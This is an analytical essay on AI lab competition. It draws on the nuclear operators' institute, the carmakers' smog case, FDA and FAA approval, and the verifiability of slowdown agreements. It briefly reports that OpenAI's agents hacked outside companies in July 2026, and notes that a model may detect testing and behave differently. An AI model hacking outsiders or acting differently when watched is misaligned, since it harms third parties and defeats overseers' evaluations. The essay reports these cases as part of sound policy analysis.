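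Longer contracts with customers would also make a delay less costly. Anthropic already offers discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending for several years. But the first lab to sign customers to such contracts would keep them longer, which makes leading more valuable. A rule that encouraged these contracts could therefore ease the pressure from investors but intensify the race for customers.

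Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests limiting AI companies' access to electricity, water and other resources for data centers, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. If the limit made labs build less, they would also have lower costs, but it would not change the contracts they have already signed.

Long-term funding, such as government loans or money from investors who agree not to sell for ten years, would give a lab time to finish its safety work. But Google's example suggests that secure funding is not enough to slow a lab down. A lab might spend the money on more chips unless the funding came with conditions on testing or speed.

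The labs cannot ease competition for talent by agreeing not to hire one another's staff, because American antitrust enforcers treat such agreements as illegal per se unless they are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by employees over such agreements. An agreement to cap researchers' pay would be just as risky. An antitrust exemption for safety work need not cover either kind of agreement. Safety is also a reason to exclude both, since researchers who can easily find another job are freer to object to what their employer is doing.

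A lab can still change how it pays employees without consulting anyone. It could release their shares over ten years instead of four, so they would gain less from a quick rise in the share price and lose more from a later disaster. But if it did this alone, it might lose recruits to a competitor that paid them sooner.

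## What happened when competitors in other industries cooperated on safety

An antitrust exemption would reduce danger only if the labs used it to make AI safer. They could also use it to spare each other the expense of being careful. Companies in other industries have cooperated in both ways. American nuclear operators set up a private organization to inspect their plants, which probably made the plants safer. American carmakers agreed to share research on smog, but according to the Justice Department they used the agreement to hold back the results.

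### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of a later presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when it covered 66 sites run by 26 power companies.

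INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that inspection only. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how managers responded to earlier mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

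INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. One executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer." Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant. INPO never published the grades, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems.

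The operators' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, could look at the grades and charged less to insure the sites with the best grades. A company that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover. No company had left by the time the commission reported in 2011.

INPO also depended on the NRC's power to close a plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the NRC shut it in 1987. The owner then proposed a recovery plan. A panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Private pressure had failed for more than two years before it succeeded, when the owner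 needed the government's permission to reopen.

### How much the institute achieved

American nuclear plants became safer. According to the commission, the industry cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with nonmembers. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies gained decades of experience with the same reactors. They also had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

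Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective than* that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was more effective than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look. He thinks the utilities created INPO because the Price-Anderson Act made each of them help pay for the others' accidents. But they had shared that liability since 1975 without setting up an inspectorate, so it apparently took an accident to convince them that they might have to pay.

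INPO had failures too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized both for inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether an inspection body can be impartial when the industry funds it.

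The operators were also unusually well placed to cooperate. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in areas where they had no competitor, so they lost no customers by helping another company's plant. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed every plant, and according to a document published by the NRC, the industry recognized that one company's actions could affect all the others.

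### The carmakers' agreement on smog

In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. In July 1955, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on the problem, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

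The arrangement went further than sharing. Judge Real described it in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) as barring any company from announcing a new device, or releasing information about one, unless the others agreed.

The agreement removed most of the reason to be first with a cleaner car. Suppose Ford could develop a device for $10 million. Without the agreement, it might collect $30 million in royalties from its rivals if California made the device compulsory, or advertise its cars as the cleanest until the others caught up. Under the agreement, its rivals would get the patent free and could veto any announcement of the device. Ford would spend $10 million and gain no advantage over them. It would also have little reason to fear that General Motors would develop the device first.

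A pollution-control device added to the cost of a car without attracting many buyers, since most of the benefit went to other people breathing the same air. Once one company showed that a device worked, regulators could require it on every car. The carmakers therefore all saved money if none of them hurried to develop one.

The Justice Department sued the carmakers in January 1969, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Fifteen states later made similar accusations in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that in 1961 the carmakers agreed not to install one device outside California until the 1963 models. The device sent fumes that leaked from the engine back into it to be burned. The states said the companies could have installed it nationwide a year earlier,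 and that at least some had been willing to.

Competition from outsiders seems to have sped up the carmakers. They had told California they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved four devices made by other firms, which meant it could soon require them. The carmakers then equipped their 1966 models with their own controls.

No court decided whether the companies had conspired to delay. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the government and the companies then spent eight months negotiating a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved it in October 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, over the objections of states and cities that wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability to use in their own lawsuits.

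Judge Real dismissed the states' and cities' remaining claims in 1973, ruling that antitrust law exists to protect competition and that he could not use it to clean the air. He called the results of the carmakers' cooperation "less than spectacular" but said the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself. The plaintiffs had chosen not to prove any specific delay, so the evidence that the carmakers delayed deliberately is mainly their motive and how quickly they moved in 1964.

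By 1973, even the plaintiffs said the carmakers were "competing like crazy." The settlement may have helped, but the Clean Air Act of 1970 had required them to cut their cars' main pollutants by about 90 percent.

The original settlement barred the carmakers from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a joint position to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which lasted five years, was less strict. It allowed joint research but still prohibited agreements to delay installing a device or to restrict a company's choice of installation date. The carmakers also could not agree to stop filing individual statements with regulators, so any of them could still say that a tougher standard was feasible. If they agreed to restrict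 publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

A similar rule would let AI labs do safety research together and share the results, but it would prohibit a joint pause because a pause is an agreement about dates.

### Safety as a defense in court

In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers failed to persuade the Supreme Court that safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. The society's code of ethics prohibited its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. If the client and engineer then couldn't agree on a price, the client could move on to another engineer but could never compare bids.

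The trial court never decided whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. The Court pointed out that the engineers' ban on competitive bidding covered every project, simple or complicated. It said that professional rules might be lawful if they make competition work better, but the engineers' rule prevented competition.

The Court also upheld an order barring the society from officially stating that competitive bidding is unethical. If the labs lost a similar case, a court might bar them from jointly declaring that fast releases are irresponsible.

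In 1972, Congress passed the Brooks Act, which requires federal agencies to choose architects and engineers by their qualifications and negotiate the price afterward. This is much the same procedure that the engineers could not legally impose by private agreement.

### Four narrow permissions

Congress has also given competitors permission to work together on particular dangers. Four laws show how limited such permission usually is.

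| Law | What it protects | Who supervises | When it ends | How much companies used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act (1950)** | Approved agreements that help national defense, including emergency preparedness | The sponsoring agency, the attorney general and the FTC | Each agreement ends after five years unless officials renew it | Mainly for military shipping in recent decades, then medical supplies from 2020 |
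| **Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998)** | Joint work and shared information on computers that might misread the year 2000 | Nobody in advance | July 2001 | Unknown, since companies did not have to register |
| **Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (2006)** | Approved agreements on developing, making and distributing vaccines and other countermeasures | The health secretary, the attorney general and the FTC | After six years at first; Congress later extended it | Little sign of use |
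| **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015)** | Sharing signs of attacks, defenses and help against them | Nobody in advance | September 2025; Congress revived it temporarily that November | Unknown between companies |

The laws that place cooperation between competitors under the closest supervision have been slow or little used. During COVID-19, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let competing companies coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Five months is longer than the usual gap between the leading AI labs. Several drug distributors and makers of antibody treatments asked for business review letters instead of using the 2006 exemption written for pandemics. The Justice Department had promised to answer such requests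 within a week.

The two laws that did not require advance supervision were quicker to use but covered less. The 1998 act did not cover agreements to fix prices or output, divide up markets or boycott anyone, and the 2015 exemption is similarly narrow.

Legal permission also doesn't guarantee that companies will share. Federal antitrust officials had already said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber information were unlikely to cause legal trouble, so the 2015 exemption mostly gave companies reassurance. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. That figure excludes what companies send each other directly, which nobody counts.

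Congress wrote all four laws to help companies do something sooner, such as supplying masks or repairing computers. None is a precedent for letting competitors agree to develop their main products more slowly.

### Why cooperation succeeded or failed

The nuclear operators and the carmakers both acted in their own interest. An operator could lose its business because of another company's accident, so it wanted the others to be careful. A carmaker lost little from a rival's dirty exhaust and saved money if they all delayed adding pollution controls.

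The two arrangements also had different terms. INPO pressed weak plants to improve and never stopped a good one from doing better, whereas the carmakers' agreement let the other companies stop any one of them from announcing that it had a cleaner car. A safety agreement among AI labs is therefore more suspicious if it prevents a lab from exceeding the agreed standard or from telling regulators what it has achieved.

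Outside authority also mattered. Offshore oil companies relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. The Interior Department adopted many of the standards as regulations. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the difference to safety culture and regulation, and recommends a government-backed oil inspectorate separate from the industry's lobby.

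AI labs could copy parts of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO paid salaries comparable to the nuclear industry's, and doing the same for AI evaluators would address Karpf's worry that they would be underpaid. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, less than Anthropic now takes in on an average day.

Other parts of INPO's system would be harder for AI labs to copy. A third of each INPO inspection team came directly from other operators, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google's engineers examine an unreleased model. The official in charge of offshore drilling raised the same problem about oil companies' secrets. Labs would need inspectors who did not work for a rival, and inspections would have to be continual, because a two-year cycle would miss several generations of models.

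The largest difference is that AI labs compete on the thing a slowdown would restrain. Nuclear operators barely competed, and carmakers could cooperate on smog while still competing on price, style and power. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, a study mainly of European law, think that sharing incidents and setting safety benchmarks can benefit every lab, but that a promise to stop competing and help a rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could require a company to effectively shut down. INPO is therefore good evidence that labs could help each other with security or testing, but poor evidence that they would keep an agreement to stop improving their models.

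The carmakers' case gives more reason to think a slowdown could work. If the allegations were true, competitors held back a technology for years by sharing what they learned and agreeing on dates. In Gan's model, labs likewise stop hurrying if they publish all their capability research. But the carmakers were holding back something that cost them money, while AI labs would be holding back what they sell. Even the carmakers had to speed up once outside firms had devices ready, and a Chinese lab or a new American one could put the same pressure on labs that had agreed to wait.

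## Whether approval before sale ended racing on safety in medicines and aircraft

The carmakers could hold back pollution controls partly because no law yet required them. American drug companies and aircraft makers cannot neglect safety as easily, because a federal agency must approve a new product before they can sell it. Amodei and supporters of the MONITOR Act want to require similar approval for frontier models.

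In medicines and aviation, requiring approval before sale largely took untested products off the market. It did not stop companies from racing to sell first, and it gave them a reason to pressure the agency whose permission they needed.

### Two disasters and two drug laws

In June 1937, a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

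Selling a toxic drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Congress then passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Part II*. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

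In 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was too thin. The company's representatives visited her office and phoned constantly, and every 60 days she asked for more data, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which harmed thousands of children there.

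Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already given it to 1,200 doctors, and about 20,000 Americans took it. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls this an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

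The 1962 amendments closed both gaps. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval, so its silence no longer counted as permission. Before testing a drug on people, they also had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. They had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA applied this last rule to older drugs too, commissioning a review of more than 3,400 that it had approved only for safety. Companies had to stop selling those that lacked evidence of effectiveness. The agency was still issuing decisions from this review in May 2026, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

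Massengill got its liquid to market quickly by skipping a few simple animal tests. Under these laws, a company that skips those tests cannot sell the drug, so it gains no lead over a careful competitor.

A company can still gain by hiding bad results, because the FDA relies mostly on data from the applicant. In 1960 the agency approved MER/29, a cholesterol drug also made by Merrell, based on animal studies that the company had falsified. The drug gave some patients cataracts. Merrell withdrew it in 1962 and later pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

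### What the 1962 law cost

Companies introduced 233 wholly new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but 76 from 1967 to 1971, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The FDA's average approval time for such drugs rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the whole decline on the new law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand for medicine, projected that relationship past 1962, and treated the shortfall from the projection as the effect of regulation. He concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. By his estimate, sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented cost the country $300 million to $400 million a year, according to Reason's *Spotlight*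 (1976).

Grabowski and colleagues point out that this method counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of regulation. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide probably made doctors and companies warier of new drugs, whatever the law required. Better science also made safety tests more thorough and more expensive.

To separate these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly at the time. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. They estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. This is better evidence than Peltzman's, because British companies faced the same scientific problems and British families had suffered far more from thalidomide. The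 law probably kept some useful drugs from patients, though it was not the only reason for the decline.

The benefits of the 1962 law are harder to measure. Peltzman found that experts rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after it passed, which suggests that requiring proof of effectiveness achieved little. The FDA's review of older drugs suggests that the requirement achieved more. By 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although many of these were combinations of existing ingredients, while Peltzman studied wholly new drugs. Nobody can count the disasters that the law prevented, so any judgment of it depends partly on how likely another disaster like thalidomide would have been without it.

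### Deadlines for the regulator

By the 1980s, drug companies and patients with serious diseases were complaining that the FDA was too slow. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees for reviews, and the agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications within six months for urgent drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

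The deadlines gave reviewers a reason to hurry even without calls from companies. An agency that misses its deadlines risks losing fees that pay its staff. Everyone can also see that it is late, whereas the harm from approving a dangerous drug may take years to appear.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this pressure made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later received a severe safety warning or left the market because they were unsafe. These problems affected 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others.

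The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the deputy director of the FDA's drug center said at a conference that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and published corrected figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures showed problems with 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

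Those percentages come from only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink to about 11 percent versus 7 percent, so the result depends heavily on whether a few dates and warnings are correct.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more years of data. It gives strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, whereas before 1992 approvals had not bunched in the sixth month. Drugs approved near the deadline again had more safety problems. Their odds of a severe new warning were about three times those of other drugs, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about seven times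 as high.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and co-authors Schick and Lanthier then challenged this study as well. They say it contained several clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for these, they found no statistically significant link between time pressure and safety. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the small numbers make it plausible.

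Regulators also seem to rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Nearly 19 percent came in December, more than double the average for other months, and drugs approved in these year-end surges had more reports of serious side effects. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays. They found that neither the diseases the December drugs treated nor the difficulty of reviewing them explained the result. But their measure relies on voluntary reports, which miss many side effects.

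Faster review could still be worth some mistakes. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that quicker access to drugs after 1992 saved patients 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most about 56,000. That upper limit may be too low. A 2005 study led by an FDA scientist estimated that the painkiller Vioxx alone, which the agency approved in about six months, caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

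The FDA has had more success saving time before the final review. Since 2012, senior officials have given companies extra guidance while they develop "breakthrough" drugs for serious diseases. This cut late-stage development time by 23 percent, and the drugs were as safe as similar ones, according to a study described in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). Less experienced companies gained the most. An AI regulator that worked with labs from the start of training might save them time without skipping tests, and help newcomers that lack large compliance departments.

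### The prize for selling first

Approval did not reduce the reward for reaching the market before a competitor. A patent lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it, usually before human trials begin. If the trials and review take 10 years, the company has 10 years left to sell without generic competition. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, each month saved adds about $83 million in protected sales.

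Drug companies will pay a lot to get a drug to market a few months sooner. Congress rewards the makers of drugs for certain neglected or rare diseases with a voucher that shortens the FDA's review of another drug by about four months, and they can sell the voucher to another company. In 2014, Sanofi and Regeneron bought one for $67.5 million because they were racing Amgen to sell a new type of cholesterol drug. Amgen applied to the FDA about three months before Sanofi and Regeneron, but they won approval in July 2015, about a month before Amgen.

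Both drugs had gone through large human trials, so the companies competed on speed without either selling an untested product. The advantage gained with the voucher was also less secure than its price suggests, since Amgen's drug went on to sell more.

Congress has reduced what drug companies lose by testing carefully. Since 1984, a company has been able to recover up to five years of the patent time it loses to testing and review. It gets back half of the time spent on human trials and all of the time spent on FDA review, as long as it did not cause delays itself. A separate rule generally keeps generic copies of a wholly new drug off the market for at least five years, whatever happens to the patent.

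AI labs have no comparable protection. A rival can release a similar model within months without infringing a patent, and a lab that spends those months on tests cannot recover the lost time. Giving the first lab a legal monopoly would solve that problem but greatly increase the reward for leading.

### How a new aircraft gets approval

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. The company and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does the analysis, laboratory tests and test flights. Once the FAA approves the design, every aircraft of that type must match it, and the company needs further approval to change the design.

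The standard requires that a failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. At that rate, 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 67 years.

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to support this system. An airline cannot fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and insurers and lenders would not accept one. A crash also becomes public within hours, investigators usually find the cause, and the manufacturer may lose orders for years.

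American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Certification alone does not explain this record, because better training, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed.

Rivalry between manufacturers has put pressure on the FAA. In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas was racing Lockheed to sell wide-body jets. After a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1972, the head of the FAA let the company fix the problem voluntarily instead of ordering it to. Two years later, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10, which crashed near Paris, killing 346 people.

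### The 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in total. In its September 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee named pressure to compete with Airbus among the main causes.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was still considering whether to design a new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Managers later kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

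The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which could tip the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. In the final design, a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing was making the software more powerful and extending it to lower speeds.

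The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing. For decades it had allowed manufacturers' employees to approve some work on its behalf, since they knew the aircraft best and the agency had too few engineers. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

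The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

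China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. Having other regulators helped because they could act without waiting for the FAA, which was closest to the manufacturer. The MAX did not carry passengers in the US again until December 2020, and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

Boeing went through certification, which took five years, but saved time and money during it by presenting a risky change as a small one. The FAA, which relied on Boeing's own employees, failed to notice. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

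Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any significant changes to them. The agency approves the individual employees who do delegated work, and a manager who interferes with them can be fined. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work that depends on those assumptions.

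The reform did not remove the pressure to hurry. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Although the FAA had already approved the jet's design, it then capped production at 38 a month until Boeing improved its quality control. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

### What would carry over to AI

Approval worked best where people could see failures, agree on tests, and rely on the product to stay the same after approval. Frontier models meet these conditions less well than aircraft or medicines do.

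| | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people see failures?** | Often, but sometimes only after years | Usually within hours | Some; misuse and accidents inside labs can stay hidden |
| **Do experts agree on the tests?** | Largely, on controlled human trials | Largely, though not always on how pilots will react | No |
| **Does the product stay the same?** | Yes | Mostly; changes need approval | Not for long |

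Some AI failures are easy to see. For example, the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 had every reason to notice. But even in aviation, where regulators learn from accidents, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. Regulators cannot count on learning from the first serious failure of an AI system if that failure could be a global catastrophe.

The lack of agreed tests is a bigger obstacle. A drug company can compare patients who take its drug with patients who don't, and neither the drug nor the disease acts differently because of the trial. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Without a settled test, an examiner also has little basis for disputing a company's claim that its product is safe. Kelsey held out against Merrell because she could ask for specific missing data.

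Labs could keep a model the same after approval, since copies of its weights are identical. But if reviews took six months, as the FDA's do for urgent drugs, labs would have to release new versions much less often. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when customers connect it to new tools. A regulator could deal with this by approving a model for particular uses, as the FDA approves a drug for particular diseases. But doctors may legally prescribe a drug for other purposes, and AI customers would probably go beyond a model's approved uses at least as freely.

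An AI regulator would also face the pressures that built up at the FDA and the FAA. With rivals only months behind, labs would lobby for short review deadlines. If the regulator depended on the labs' fees and borrowed their engineers, it would have both agencies' weaknesses. Congress could fund it separately and let it extend a deadline without losing money whenever the evidence was unclear.

The hardest difference to address is when the danger begins. An untested drug in a laboratory harms nobody, and a prototype aircraft mainly endangers its crew and the people beneath it. But an AI model can harm outsiders during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

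The 1962 drug law is a better precedent for this problem than approval before sale. After thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans without ever going on sale, Congress made companies submit their plans before the first human trial. Companies must now wait 30 days after submitting them, and the FDA can stop the trial. An AI law could require similar notice before a lab gives a new model internet access or lets it work on the lab's own code.

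## Whether companies and governments can check that limits are kept

A lab could break a rule on how it uses new models internally, and outsiders might see nothing until its next release. People who expect inspections to work can support keeping the labs separate and binding them by agreement or law. If they instead expect labs to hide their work, they have more reason to support merging them, since a single owner can see everything, or to fear that a careful lab would just lose its lead.

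Checking also has to be fast. A lab that learns of a rival's cheating a year late may already have lost.

### What a lab can gain before anyone notices

Fudenberg and Koh extend their two-firm model to study this problem. Each firm now develops its technology in private, and its rival sees an advance only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag.

Suppose two labs agree to develop at half speed, the fastest pace safety research can keep up with, and each deploys a model six months after building it. On January 1, Lab A secretly goes to full speed. Until July 1, Lab B sees only models built before the breach, so it keeps to half speed. By then Lab A has made six months' worth of full-speed progress and Lab B has made three months' worth. Lab B then speeds up, but it can only match Lab A's speed, so Lab A keeps its three-month lead.

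The lead equals the lag multiplied by (1 − g), where g is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a one-month lag would give Lab A a lead of about two weeks, and a one-year lag would give it six months. Lab A weighs the extra profit from this lead against the danger of the race that its cheating would start, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

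The lag before the firms can see each other's work matters only when the hazard of racing is in a middle range. They can then keep to the safe pace only if the lag is below a certain limit. If the hazard is lower, they won't keep to that pace even if the lag is almost zero. If it is higher, they can keep to it at any lag, because neither wants to face the danger even if it can cheat unnoticed.

In the earlier example, a firm's own progress at full speed raised its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowered it by 10 percent a year, and the middle range covered yearly hazards from 5 to 10 percent. If the firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year, the formula gives a limit of about 4.7 years at a 7 percent hazard but only about one year at 5.5 percent. These limits are long because profits in the example change slowly. If everything happened ten times as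 fast, the limits would fall to less than six months and about five weeks.

If two firms both expect a race, they will race whatever the lag, so inspections can make restraint possible but can't guarantee it. The model also assumes that technology is harmless until a firm deploys it. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July showed that this assumption is too optimistic, so governments have a reason to inspect unreleased AI models even if rivals trust each other.

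### How far internal models run ahead

Labs gain from models they have not released. In September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that he said Astra had made his team so much more productive that some products planned for mid-2027 would be ready about six months early. Sottiaux was promoting a product, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

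Public statements are a poor guide to what is happening inside a lab. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. In a fuller private report, it gave a central estimate just under 2 but considered a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a rival could not tell from it whether Anthropic's research was 1.2 times as fast as before or nearly twice as fast.

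METR saw much more between August 12 and October 29, including internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Public releases don't show this, because staff start using new models before they are released.

Even with this access, METR could not measure Anthropic's speed precisely. Most of its team thought that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about the benchmarks. An inspector with similar evidence could not tell whether a lab had obeyed a law limiting it to 1.5 times its old pace. Inspectors would find it easier to check how many chips a lab used for research, or when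 it began using a new model.

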